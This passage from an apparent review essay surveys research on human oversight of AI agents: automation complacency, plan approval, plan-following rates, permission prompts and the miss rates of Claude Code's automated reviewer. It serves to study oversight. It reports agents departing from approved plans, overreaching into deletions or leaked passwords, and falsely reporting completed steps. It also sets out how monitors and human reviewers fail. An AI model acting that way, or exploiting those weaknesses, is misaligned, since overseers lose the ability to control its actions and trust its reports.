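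Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Every descent contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance contained incompatible goals. In others, the clearance was sound, but the automation was going to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots could reject the proposed actions or intervene, but they often did not because they missed the conflict, especially under time pressure.

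The pilots were particularly poor at detecting conflicts in how the automation would carry out a clearance, and were most likely to miss these conflicts when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the system and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what the automation would do. A pilot who checks whether the aircraft is doing what was asked may not look for additional changes.

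*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes one such change. When a pilot selects a different landing runway, some flight computers delete the altitude restrictions entered for the descent, on the assumption that the new runway needs a new approach. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to obey those restrictions. Pilots often don't notice the deletion. A booking site could cause a similar error if it cleared the "free cancellation" filter whenever the agent changed the dates. A user who approved the new dates would have no reason to check the filter.

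People can miss relevant information even when it is displayed. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page containing the evidence of an error still missed the error. The page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

In a 1999 simulator study that Olson also describes, some pilots used a system that loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically, so they did not have to enter the numbers by hand. These pilots knew less about the aircraft's state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some responded late or wrongly assumed the autopilot was faulty and tried to fix it.

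Greater suspicion of the automation did not seem to solve the problem, since a pilot can distrust it without knowing which number to check. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), Olson's dissertation on the same kinds of conflict, found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to poor detection.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

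These experiments suggest that automation improves performance while it works but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested this idea in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 18 earlier experiments. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when a system takes over later stages of a task or works at a higher level within a stage.

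As the degree of automation increased, people performed better in routine conditions and had a lower workload, but they had poorer situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. Wickens and others call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees, the harder they fall.

More automation can still be better despite this effect. Suppose a more automated agent saves the user an extra five minutes on every task that goes right and wastes an extra 95 minutes on every task that goes wrong. The user gains time on average as long as fewer than one task in 20 goes wrong. But that gain would hardly make up for a failure that deleted a company's database.

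Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, questioned whether the effect occurs outside simple laboratory tasks. They used data from licensed nuclear operating crews carrying out realistic procedures in a simulator of a complete power plant. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation instead of falling. The expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear either.

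Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied in the same issue of the journal. They accepted that their meta-analysis had lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces, but raised five objections to the new experiment:

- The failures were in the plant, where a valve would not close, and not in the automated system that guided the crews through procedures.
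- The measure of awareness asked which plant readings mattered, not what those readings currently were.
- The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further "out of the loop", but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect on performance after failures.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both halves of the trade-off.

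The objection about the valve is the most important one for people who oversee agents. The crews had working automation to help them with a broken plant. A programmer is in a similar position when a server fails while the coding agent works properly, and more automation may well help then. But the lumberjack effect concerns cases where the agent itself makes the mistake, and the nuclear experiment provides little evidence about those.

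But the reply doesn't show that the trade-off exists in complex work, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open. The 18 experiments make it reasonable to expect that users will recover less well from errors when an agent is more autonomous, but they are a poor basis for predicting the size of the difference.

### How agent users differ from operators

Some of the conditions behind these findings also exist when people use agents. Users divide their attention, lose practice at work they delegate, and approve actions without always being able to predict the consequences. Other conditions differ, some in ways that could make monitoring easier and others in ways that could make it harder.

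The pilots and nuclear crews had trained for years on particular systems. Even so, Olson reports that most pilots surveyed said automated systems had surprised them. Most agent users have no comparable training in how their agent fails, although they may know the task well. Someone who has booked dozens of hotels knows what a refundable rate looks like, but may not know that an agent can report completing a step it never took.

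Cockpit displays also stay largely the same from one flight to the next, so pilots can learn where to look, whereas an agent's trace contains new text for every task. But a user can ask an agent to explain itself, and an agent can ask about an unclear instruction. Olson identified the lack of both abilities as a cause of breakdowns between pilots and automation. The explanations help only if they are accurate, and an agent can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its action.

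Participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation had to look for one well-defined kind of event, a malfunction that the automation had missed. Agent errors vary far more (the MANDATE taxonomy has 23 categories), and a user who watches for one kind may overlook another. Users may therefore detect agent errors less often than the older experiments suggest, particularly errors they have rarely or never seen.

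The clearest advantage of agents is that a user can usually pause one and spend ten minutes working out what happened. Bainbridge distinguished processes that can simply be shut down from those, such as an aircraft in flight, that someone has to keep stable. The extra time helps with slow recovery, but only if the user has noticed the error and the agent has not yet done anything irreversible.

Agents probably also fail more often than autopilots do, which gives users more practice in catching mistakes. Rare failures are the hardest to stay alert for, and they should become a larger part of the problem as agents improve.

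### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and extend it, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals while following a long, fast stream of agent activity and approving actions. They come to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also do less of the underlying work themselves and lose the knowledge they need to judge it.

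Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop that plant operators did not face. Developers often train and evaluate models using signals from users, including approvals. A tired user is more likely to approve a fluent summary without checking it. If developers treat that approval as evidence of good work, training may unintentionally favour agents that produce confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which encourage users to check less.

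To counter these effects, Mitchell and colleagues recommend changing both interfaces and working conditions. An interface could ask users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. An employer could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, have people regularly work without AI, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge their performance.

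Critics might say that the cognitive effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people evaluate the results a search engine returns, but with an agent they have to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing.

This reply explains why adaptation might be difficult but doesn't show that it will fail. Anthropic's usage data offer some support for the critics, since experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often. Much of the evidence for lasting harm is also indirect, such as programmers' accounts of their own fading attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A direct test would measure how many agent errors the same people catch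 before and after months of overseeing an agent.

Better explanations, traces and logs are necessary, as Mitchell and colleagues agree, but they may not be enough. Explanations can be wrong, users rarely study them in detail, and reading them critically takes the same skills that heavy use of agents may weaken. Better logs also don't relieve a reviewer's fatigue after six hours of approvals. These limits are a good reason to combine interface changes with changes to working conditions, though it's unclear how much each would contribute.

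The most ambitious objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once developers align agents with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, that laws and safety policies require oversight now, and that users with conflicting needs will always find some behaviour wrong. They add that training agents on users' preferences can't repair oversight if the users' judgement has already deteriorated.

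A weaker version of the objection is harder to dismiss, because agents don't have to be perfect to make up for worse oversight. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors a month and its user catches 60% of them, so 40 get through. If a better agent makes only 20 errors and its user, now out of practice, catches 10% of them, 18 get through, which is less than half as many. Switching to the better agent would do more harm overall only if the average missed error became more than about 2.2 times as damaging as before.

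## Does approving a plan first prevent errors?

Plan approval lets the user check for errors before the agent starts, whereas pilots and plant operators usually have to catch them while the system is running. The user can take as long as they like and has less to read, since a booking that needs 40 clicks might have a six-line plan. But approval can prevent an error only if it shows in the plan and the user recognises it.

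### Errors that a plan can reveal

Designs differ in how closely the agent must follow a plan once the user has accepted or edited it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predefined plans, which the agent follows without changes, from sequential plans, which it updates after each step's result. If the booking site turns out to have no refund filter, the hotel agent can adapt only if its plan is sequential, and it will then be following steps the user never approved unless it asks again.

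Some invented errors from the Lisbon booking show what a user could learn from the plan.

| Error | Does the plan show it? |
|---|---|
| The agent has misread "free cancellation" as "free breakfast" | Yes, if the plan names the filter |
| The agent intends to book an airport transfer as well | Yes, if the plan lists the transfer |
| The agent has forgotten to check the refund terms | Only as a missing step |
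| The agent clicks the wrong rate | No |
| The price rises at checkout | No, although the plan could set a limit in advance |

Missing steps are harder to spot than wrong ones, because the user has to think of something that is not on the screen. Vague steps can also hide errors. A step like "Choose a suitable hotel" looks reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the agent remembers what the user meant by suitable.

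### Editing good and bad plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan editing with 248 online participants. Each person used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan, with no real money involved. About half could edit the agent's plan before it ran, and the others had to accept it. Within each group, about half checked every action and could correct it, while the rest let the agent carry out the plan alone. Three of the tasks had a sound plan and three had a flawed one.

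On average, participants got the correct result in about half of the tasks, whichever group they were in:

| | Agent acts alone | User checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| User has to accept the plan | 54% | 53% |
| User can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

These averages did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but they combine opposite effects on different tasks. In the currency task, the user wanted to make two transactions. The plan put both into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. Nobody who had to accept this plan got the correct result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it.

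Editing the plan made results worse in the alarm task, where the original plan was sound. When the agent acted alone, 95% of people who accepted the plan got the correct result, compared with 75% of those who could edit it. Editing lowered the average quality of all three sound plans and one of the flawed ones. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added them only 183 times, and one complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed". Some participants may have removed details that the agent needed.

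Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who could not edit the plans, 80% to 89% trusted the currency plan, which never worked. Averaged across the tasks, this group distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the sound ones, so their detection rate was no higher than their false alarm rate and d′ was close to zero. The flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, which should have made participants more suspicious of them.

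This comparison is slightly unfair to the participants, because a flawed plan did not always lead to failure. The imperfect plan for paying a credit card bill still produced the correct result more than 70% of the time when people had to accept it. But letting people edit the plans didn't significantly improve their judgement on any task, and it made it worse on the alarm task.

He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people by looking plausible, since they were neatly organised and covered most of the request. One participant who found planning difficult wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The currency plan would look fine to almost anyone who read it as ordinary English. To see the flaw, participants had to remember from a tutorial that the agent turned each step into a single action.

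A sound plan did not guarantee success either. The agent produced the wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where its plan had the top rating. In almost all of these failures, it either filled in a detail of an action incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action. On the trip to Japan, it tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Only 3% to 6% of people got the correct result when the agent acted alone, compared with 22% to 23% when they checked each action. Checking helped because it took place at the step where the error occurred, but most of these users still ended up with the wrong trip.

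People who edited plans reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and were less confident in the plans. He and colleagues concluded that involving users in execution helped more consistently than involving them in planning.

The study's agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current agents. The finding that people trusted tidy but faulty plans is more likely to hold for newer models, which write at least as fluently. However, participants received a bonus of only £0.05 for each good plan and each correct result, so they had less reason to be careful than people moving their own savings.

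### Fewer problematic actions, but no better at correcting them

Later work on live websites was more favourable to planning. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of overseeing an agent in a study with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how the user and the agent divided the work (delegation structure) and in how engaged the user was while the agent worked.

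Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies. Users' success at intervening once such an action became visible did not improve as strongly or as reliably.

Plan approval can still be worthwhile if the agent takes fewer problematic actions and users correct the same share of them, because fewer then remain uncorrected.

Interviews and comments from participants help explain why correction was harder to improve. Whether people intervened depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement. Chen and colleagues conclude that maximising human involvement is not enough for effective oversight. Participants' ratings did not favour a single strategy overall. The ratings differed most clearly on trust, and those differences depended on the context.

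The two experiments conflict less than they first appear to, because they measured different outcomes and made different comparisons. He and colleagues counted correct results, while Chen and colleagues counted problematic actions, and an agent can book a poor itinerary without doing anything problematic. Every agent in He and colleagues' experiment worked from a plan, so the experiment measured the effect of letting users edit it. Chen and colleagues compared plan-based oversight with other kinds. Working from a plan may prevent some errors while the user's edits add little. Researchers could test this by comparing users who approve a plan with users whose agent makes a plan they never see.

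### Planning together

In some systems, the user and agent write the plan together, which is called co-planning. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an experimental agent that drafts a plan once it judges the task well specified, then shows it to the user in an editor. The designers expected that users could add their knowledge of how to do the task, might plan better than the agent in some fields, and could watch the agent less closely while it worked. The interface also tracks progress by counting completed steps.

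*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar system for scientific researchers. The plan is part of a document that also shows who is responsible for each step and how far the work has got. The user and the agent can both carry out steps, and they can alternate between planning and doing, so a researcher who gets an unexpected result can change the rest of the plan. Participants in He and colleagues' study could not change the plan during execution, so anyone who noticed the missing currency transaction at that stage could not add a step for it.

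According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), studies of Cocoa, Magentic-UI and another system, CowPilot, found that agents performed better with human help than alone. This supports keeping people involved, but it is weak evidence for plan approval in particular, because users of such systems can also help during the task. The third benefit Magentic-UI's designers hoped for, watching the agent less closely, is safe only if the agent sticks to the plan.

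### Developers who rely on the plan

Some professional programmers already assume that approving a plan first prevents errors. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversaw coding agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and almost all used agents several times a week.

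These developers put in much of their effort before the agent started a task. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must not delete, drafted plans with it and divided large jobs into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, probably because the pieces were small enough to finish quickly. Two said that correcting an agent partway through was inefficient and unreliable. One of the two usually stopped the agent, rewrote the prompt and started again.

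Many developers took shortcuts when reviewing the finished work. Some assumed the agent had followed the plan, and judged the code by the plan's quality. Others relied on passing tests, skimmed the agent's summaries and explanations, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer who reviewed the plan said of the agent, "I don't care what it does in between." But another insisted on reading and approving every line.

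Planning was difficult even for these experienced users, who often didn't know how much detail an agent needed. One imagined asking for a program that plans a journey from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent might build exactly that, whereas a good programmer would realise that the traveller also needs to set the length of the stop. A developer could easily approve a plan that omits this requirement, because they would mentally fill it in without noticing the gap.

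The interviews show that developers rely on plans, but not how often this makes them miss an error. That depends on how closely agents follow their plans, which two other research groups measured without human users.

### Do agents follow their plans?

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 attempts by a coding agent to fix software bugs, across four language models. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The plan came from the agent's built-in instructions rather than from a user, and nothing forced the agent to follow it.

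The researchers scored each attempt on three measures. Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out. Order is the share that it carried out in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds kinds of work that are not in the plan. The overall score is

compliance = ∛(coverage × order × fidelity).

An agent that finds the code and patches it, but never reproduces the bug or validates the patch, scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity. Its compliance is about 0.63, which seems high given that it skipped half the plan, including the final check.

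Compliance varied widely between models. Devstral-small usually carried out all four phases in order but added others. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but often skipped phases or changed their order. Compliance also fell by an average of 13% on a harder set of bugs. Liu and colleagues suspect that the plan loses influence as the agent's context fills with files, error messages and its own earlier reasoning. If so, agents would be most likely to depart from their plans on long tasks, where users have the strongest reason to rely on a plan instead of watching the agent.

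Oota and colleagues found that agents were less likely to follow longer plans. In one of their tests, a model wrote a plan and then chose its actions one at a time with the plan in view. A run counted as following the plan only if the agent completed every step the researchers could check, in order, though it could take other actions in between. On three of the four benchmarks, 12% to 45% of runs met this standard. The rates were higher on the fourth, WebArena, but the paper's text and table give different figures. On Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, the three models followed 25% to 39% of plans with four or five steps, but only 4% to 11% of those with more than ten.

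The standard is strict, since one skipped step makes a run fail, and the automatic check was imprecise. Its agreement with two human annotators was modest, at kappa values (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.31 and 0.34. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35. If people who study an agent's record closely often disagree about whether it followed the plan, a user who glances at the result is unlikely to know.

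Neither group tested the strongest current models, which may follow plans more closely. Departing from a plan also isn't always a mistake. When the plan required them to reproduce the bug, some agents in Liu and colleagues' study wrote a faulty test and then kept trying to make their code pass it. With no plan, the same models skipped the test and fixed the bug. But all four models fixed more bugs overall with the standard plan than without one.

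Changing a plan could do more damage than removing it. Success fell when the researchers deleted the reproduction phase, even for models that often skipped it anyway. Part of the drop came from DeepSeek-R1, which began to issue malformed commands. Adding a sensible step could also reduce success. When the plan told agents to run the existing tests first, DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs, probably because the long test output distracted it from the repair. A user who tidies up a plan could cause similar problems without realising it, as some of those who edited the alarm plan may have done.

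### Making approval count

Repeating the plan is a simple way to get an agent to follow it more closely. When Liu and colleagues inserted the standard plan into the agent's context every five steps, all four models fixed more bugs, but only DeepSeek-V3 clearly followed the plan more closely.

A stricter method is to have ordinary software give the agent one part of the plan at a time. In Oota and colleagues' tests on simulated household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 44% of the time without a written plan and 48% with one it could ignore. When software divided the job into subtasks and assigned them in turn, success rose to 84%. A method that tried several plans and kept the best result reached 92%, but it also had extra attempts. The gains were much smaller when the same model fixed software bugs, rising from 36% with an optional plan to 44% with the best enforced method.

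Enforcing an approved plan makes the user's approval more meaningful, but it also makes the agent carry out any mistake the user approved, so it is more important that people can judge the plan. In the study by He and colleagues, plan quality correlated moderately with correct results (0.40), while Oota and colleagues found almost no correlation on the household tasks (at most 0.18). This may be because He and colleagues deliberately included bad plans, whereas most plans for the household tasks scored above 2.4 out of 3. Reviewing plans may help users catch bad ones but reveal little about which of several good-looking plans will work.

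He and colleagues suggest showing the action the agent expects to take beside each step of the plan, so users can see the effect of their edits before anything runs. In the currency task, users would have seen a single transaction next to a step that described two.

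## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve each one?

A permission prompt appears just before the agent acts, so it can stop mistakes that wouldn't show up in a plan, such as clicking the wrong hotel rate. The agent waits for an answer, so the user can take as long as they need to read the request. But the user may already have answered dozens of similar prompts, nearly all about harmless actions.

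### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of how well people use approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

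The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other two figures follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

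Together, the testers and the reviewer would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, only about half a percentage point more than the reviewer alone. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed if their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's. They caught 6, which suggests that commands hard for the reviewer were also hard for people. The combined total could be lower in practice, because a person who knows that a reliable reviewer is also checking may pay less attention.

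Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with habituation, the weakening of a response to something seen repeatedly. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

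Habituation can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Showing them fewer prompts might have kept the detection rate at 17%, which would still be poor.

### What approval rates can show

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic had put the figure at 93% in March. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

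Approval rates alone can't show how many errors people missed. If five of 1,000 commands were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only those five would have an approval rate of 99.5%. An approval rate of 97% would prove that users had missed something only if more than 3% of the commands should have been rejected.

Users reject plans far more often, at 39%. Anthropic treats the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may well be true, but a plan also gives users more to object to because it covers many actions. If each action had an independent 3% chance of being one the user would reject, a plan with 16 actions would have a 39% chance of containing at least one. Users can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, even if nothing in it is dangerous.

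The approval rate also leaves out many decisions that users make in advance. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users may have stopped reading prompts, or judged that they weren't worth reading. The experiment is more informative than these figures because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

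### Objections to the experiment

Anthropic tested its own product and used the results to justify making it the default. The company says that an outside vendor ran the sessions and that the testers didn't know what the sessions were measuring. That makes it less likely that anyone influenced the testers' answers, but the choice of commands could still have favoured the reviewer, for example if they resembled the ones Anthropic had designed it to block. The announcement doesn't list the commands.

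Anthropic also gives no false alarm rates for the experiment, but the reviewer probably did not reach 89% by blocking almost everything. In an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, it blocked only 0.4%, whereas users reject 3% of real prompts.

Another objection is that the testers had no project of their own at stake. A developer has more reason to protect years of work than a folder created for a study. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

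Anthropic examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 and had a model grade how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated reviewer.

This comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged manual and automated sessions, and a difference could reverse the result. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automated ones out of equal numbers of each, the same percentages would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful automated ones, so the automated reviewer would have done worse. Users also choose their mode, and some may choose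 manual approval because their work is riskier, so these figures support the experiment's findings only weakly.

A small independent experiment found that people were much better at catching unnecessary actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary ones and about 6% of the necessary ones.

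These participants had nothing at stake either, so low stakes alone can't explain Anthropic's 13.6%. Several other differences between the studies could help explain it. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions instead of commands, saw only 18 prompts, and had no other work to do. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. The two studies also measured different things. People approved a call to the airport 88% of the time and a public post about the trip only 21% of the time, but some who allowed the call may have found it helpful.

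### How developers say they handle prompts

Many professional developers admit to approving actions without looking closely, even though they have projects at stake. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other respondents, 67% said they did, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

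Developers can review the code an agent writes later, but this does not replace reviewing its actions, because a command that deletes a database or sends a password to another server may leave no trace in the code.

About 36% of developers often let the agent use the internet or a connected service without close review, while 21% did the same when it tried to read passwords or other sensitive files. Some of these approvals may be sensible, since an agent in an isolated test environment can do little harm. Developers who inspected the exact code changes were also more careful about several risky types of action, including destructive commands.

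Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how long and how often people had used agents, but awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Just over three-quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time.

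Saving attention for risky requests is reasonable if users can recognise them. But if nearly half of Anthropic's testers had read the dangerous prompt carefully and understood it, they would have blocked far more than 13.6%. Although the testers were different people in a different setting, the gap is a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

People also become more lenient when they review agents' code, although accepting finished code is a different decision from answering an approval prompt. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of code written by people did not rise over the same months, so the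 reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work would have been reasonable, but the study had no measure of code quality that could settle this.

### What the prompt tells the user

Users approve some harmful actions because the prompt gives them too little information to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including wiped drives and leaked passwords. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these incidents. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; six reports involved both.

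One uninformative prompt was a routine-looking request to run a setup script, and it didn't show what the script contained. Another showed a long string of shell commands for replacing one word in a file, and included an option to stop being asked about that kind of edit. We can't estimate from public reports how often such prompts cause harm, because people have little reason to report a prompt that worked. The reports do show how uninformative prompts and users turning prompts off reinforce each other, since users who learn little from prompts have less reason to keep them on.

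Older permission systems had similar problems. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on Android phones, which found that few users paid attention to or understood the list of permissions shown when they installed an app. People also tended to accept consent boxes that resembled familiar boilerplate. But a large field study of browser security warnings found that their effectiveness depended strongly on their design. Inattention therefore depends partly on how the prompt is designed, and designers can reduce it.

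Hossain and colleagues tested whether people catch an agent's unsafe actions by having 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a report, which looks fine, but the agent built the report from the raw invoices. A user who saw only the final request couldn't tell that it broke the summary-only rule.

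Each volunteer saw one of four prompts. The simplest gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined consequence, without saying whether the action was allowed. The last column below gives d′, calculated from the study's counts. It measures how well people tell unsafe requests from harmless ones.

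| Prompt | Unsafe requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds | 1.26 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds | 1.45 |
| Instruction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds | 1.60 |
| Combined consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds | 1.77 |

People became somewhat more suspicious as the prompts improved, but they also became better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Most of the gain came from adding information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, since only 20 people saw each prompt. The better prompts took about twice as long to judge as the simplest one. That may be acceptable for a handful of important decisions, but at 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes.

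Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, a far higher share than would be likely in normal use. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when unsafe requests are rare, but they couldn't test whether a better prompt delays it because each session had only 12 decisions.

### Standing rules and automated reviewers

If people stop reading prompts, an obvious response is to show fewer. Yan tested two ways to do this. In one, 35 people set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but these people blocked only about 40% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 59.6% for those who approved each action individually.

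The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were "ask", which put off the decision until the prompt appeared. People then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they saw. None of the tasks required private information, so "never" would have been the ideal rule for it, but only 10 of the 35 people chose that. "Ask" was still a reasonable choice, because people couldn't know what the tasks would require when they set the rule.

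In the other arrangement, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven unnecessary actions, but the 44 users approved 46% of them. In Anthropic's experiment, if the reviewer had referred the 937 commands it flagged as suspicious to the testers, and they had answered as they actually did, the testers would have stopped only 137. They might have been more careful if the prompts had come with a warning. Still, an automated reviewer's detection rate is a poor measure of safety if an inattentive user can overrule the reviewer.

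Claude Code's reviewer therefore blocks actions itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it decides. The agent doesn't need review to read files or to make edits inside the project. Other actions go through a quick filter that leans towards blocking, and if the filter would block an action, a second stage reasons about it more carefully. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to allow an action.

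Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The quick filter alone missed 6.6% of them and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Because the test included only 52 such actions, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history of the code. An attentive user has an advantage because they know what they meant. Anthropic accepted that the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends personal review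 for high-stakes changes to live systems. The August experiment doesn't contradict this advice, since it measured average testers in a long series of prompts, not a specialist checking one risky change.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. By then, the agent has repeatedly attempted things it shouldn't, or the reviewer has repeatedly been wrong. The user has to tell which, and may have had little recent practice in doing so.

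Automated review has spread since the experiment. In August, Anthropic made it the default for Claude Code on individual and team plans, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions make it the default on every plan. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions on individual and team plans in most of its Claude apps. The published safety data cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well the reviewer judges an email or a purchase.

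In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 permission systems from research papers and open-source projects. They concluded that commercial agents tend to offer review by a model as the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users can't always control that review.

### Approving effects instead of commands

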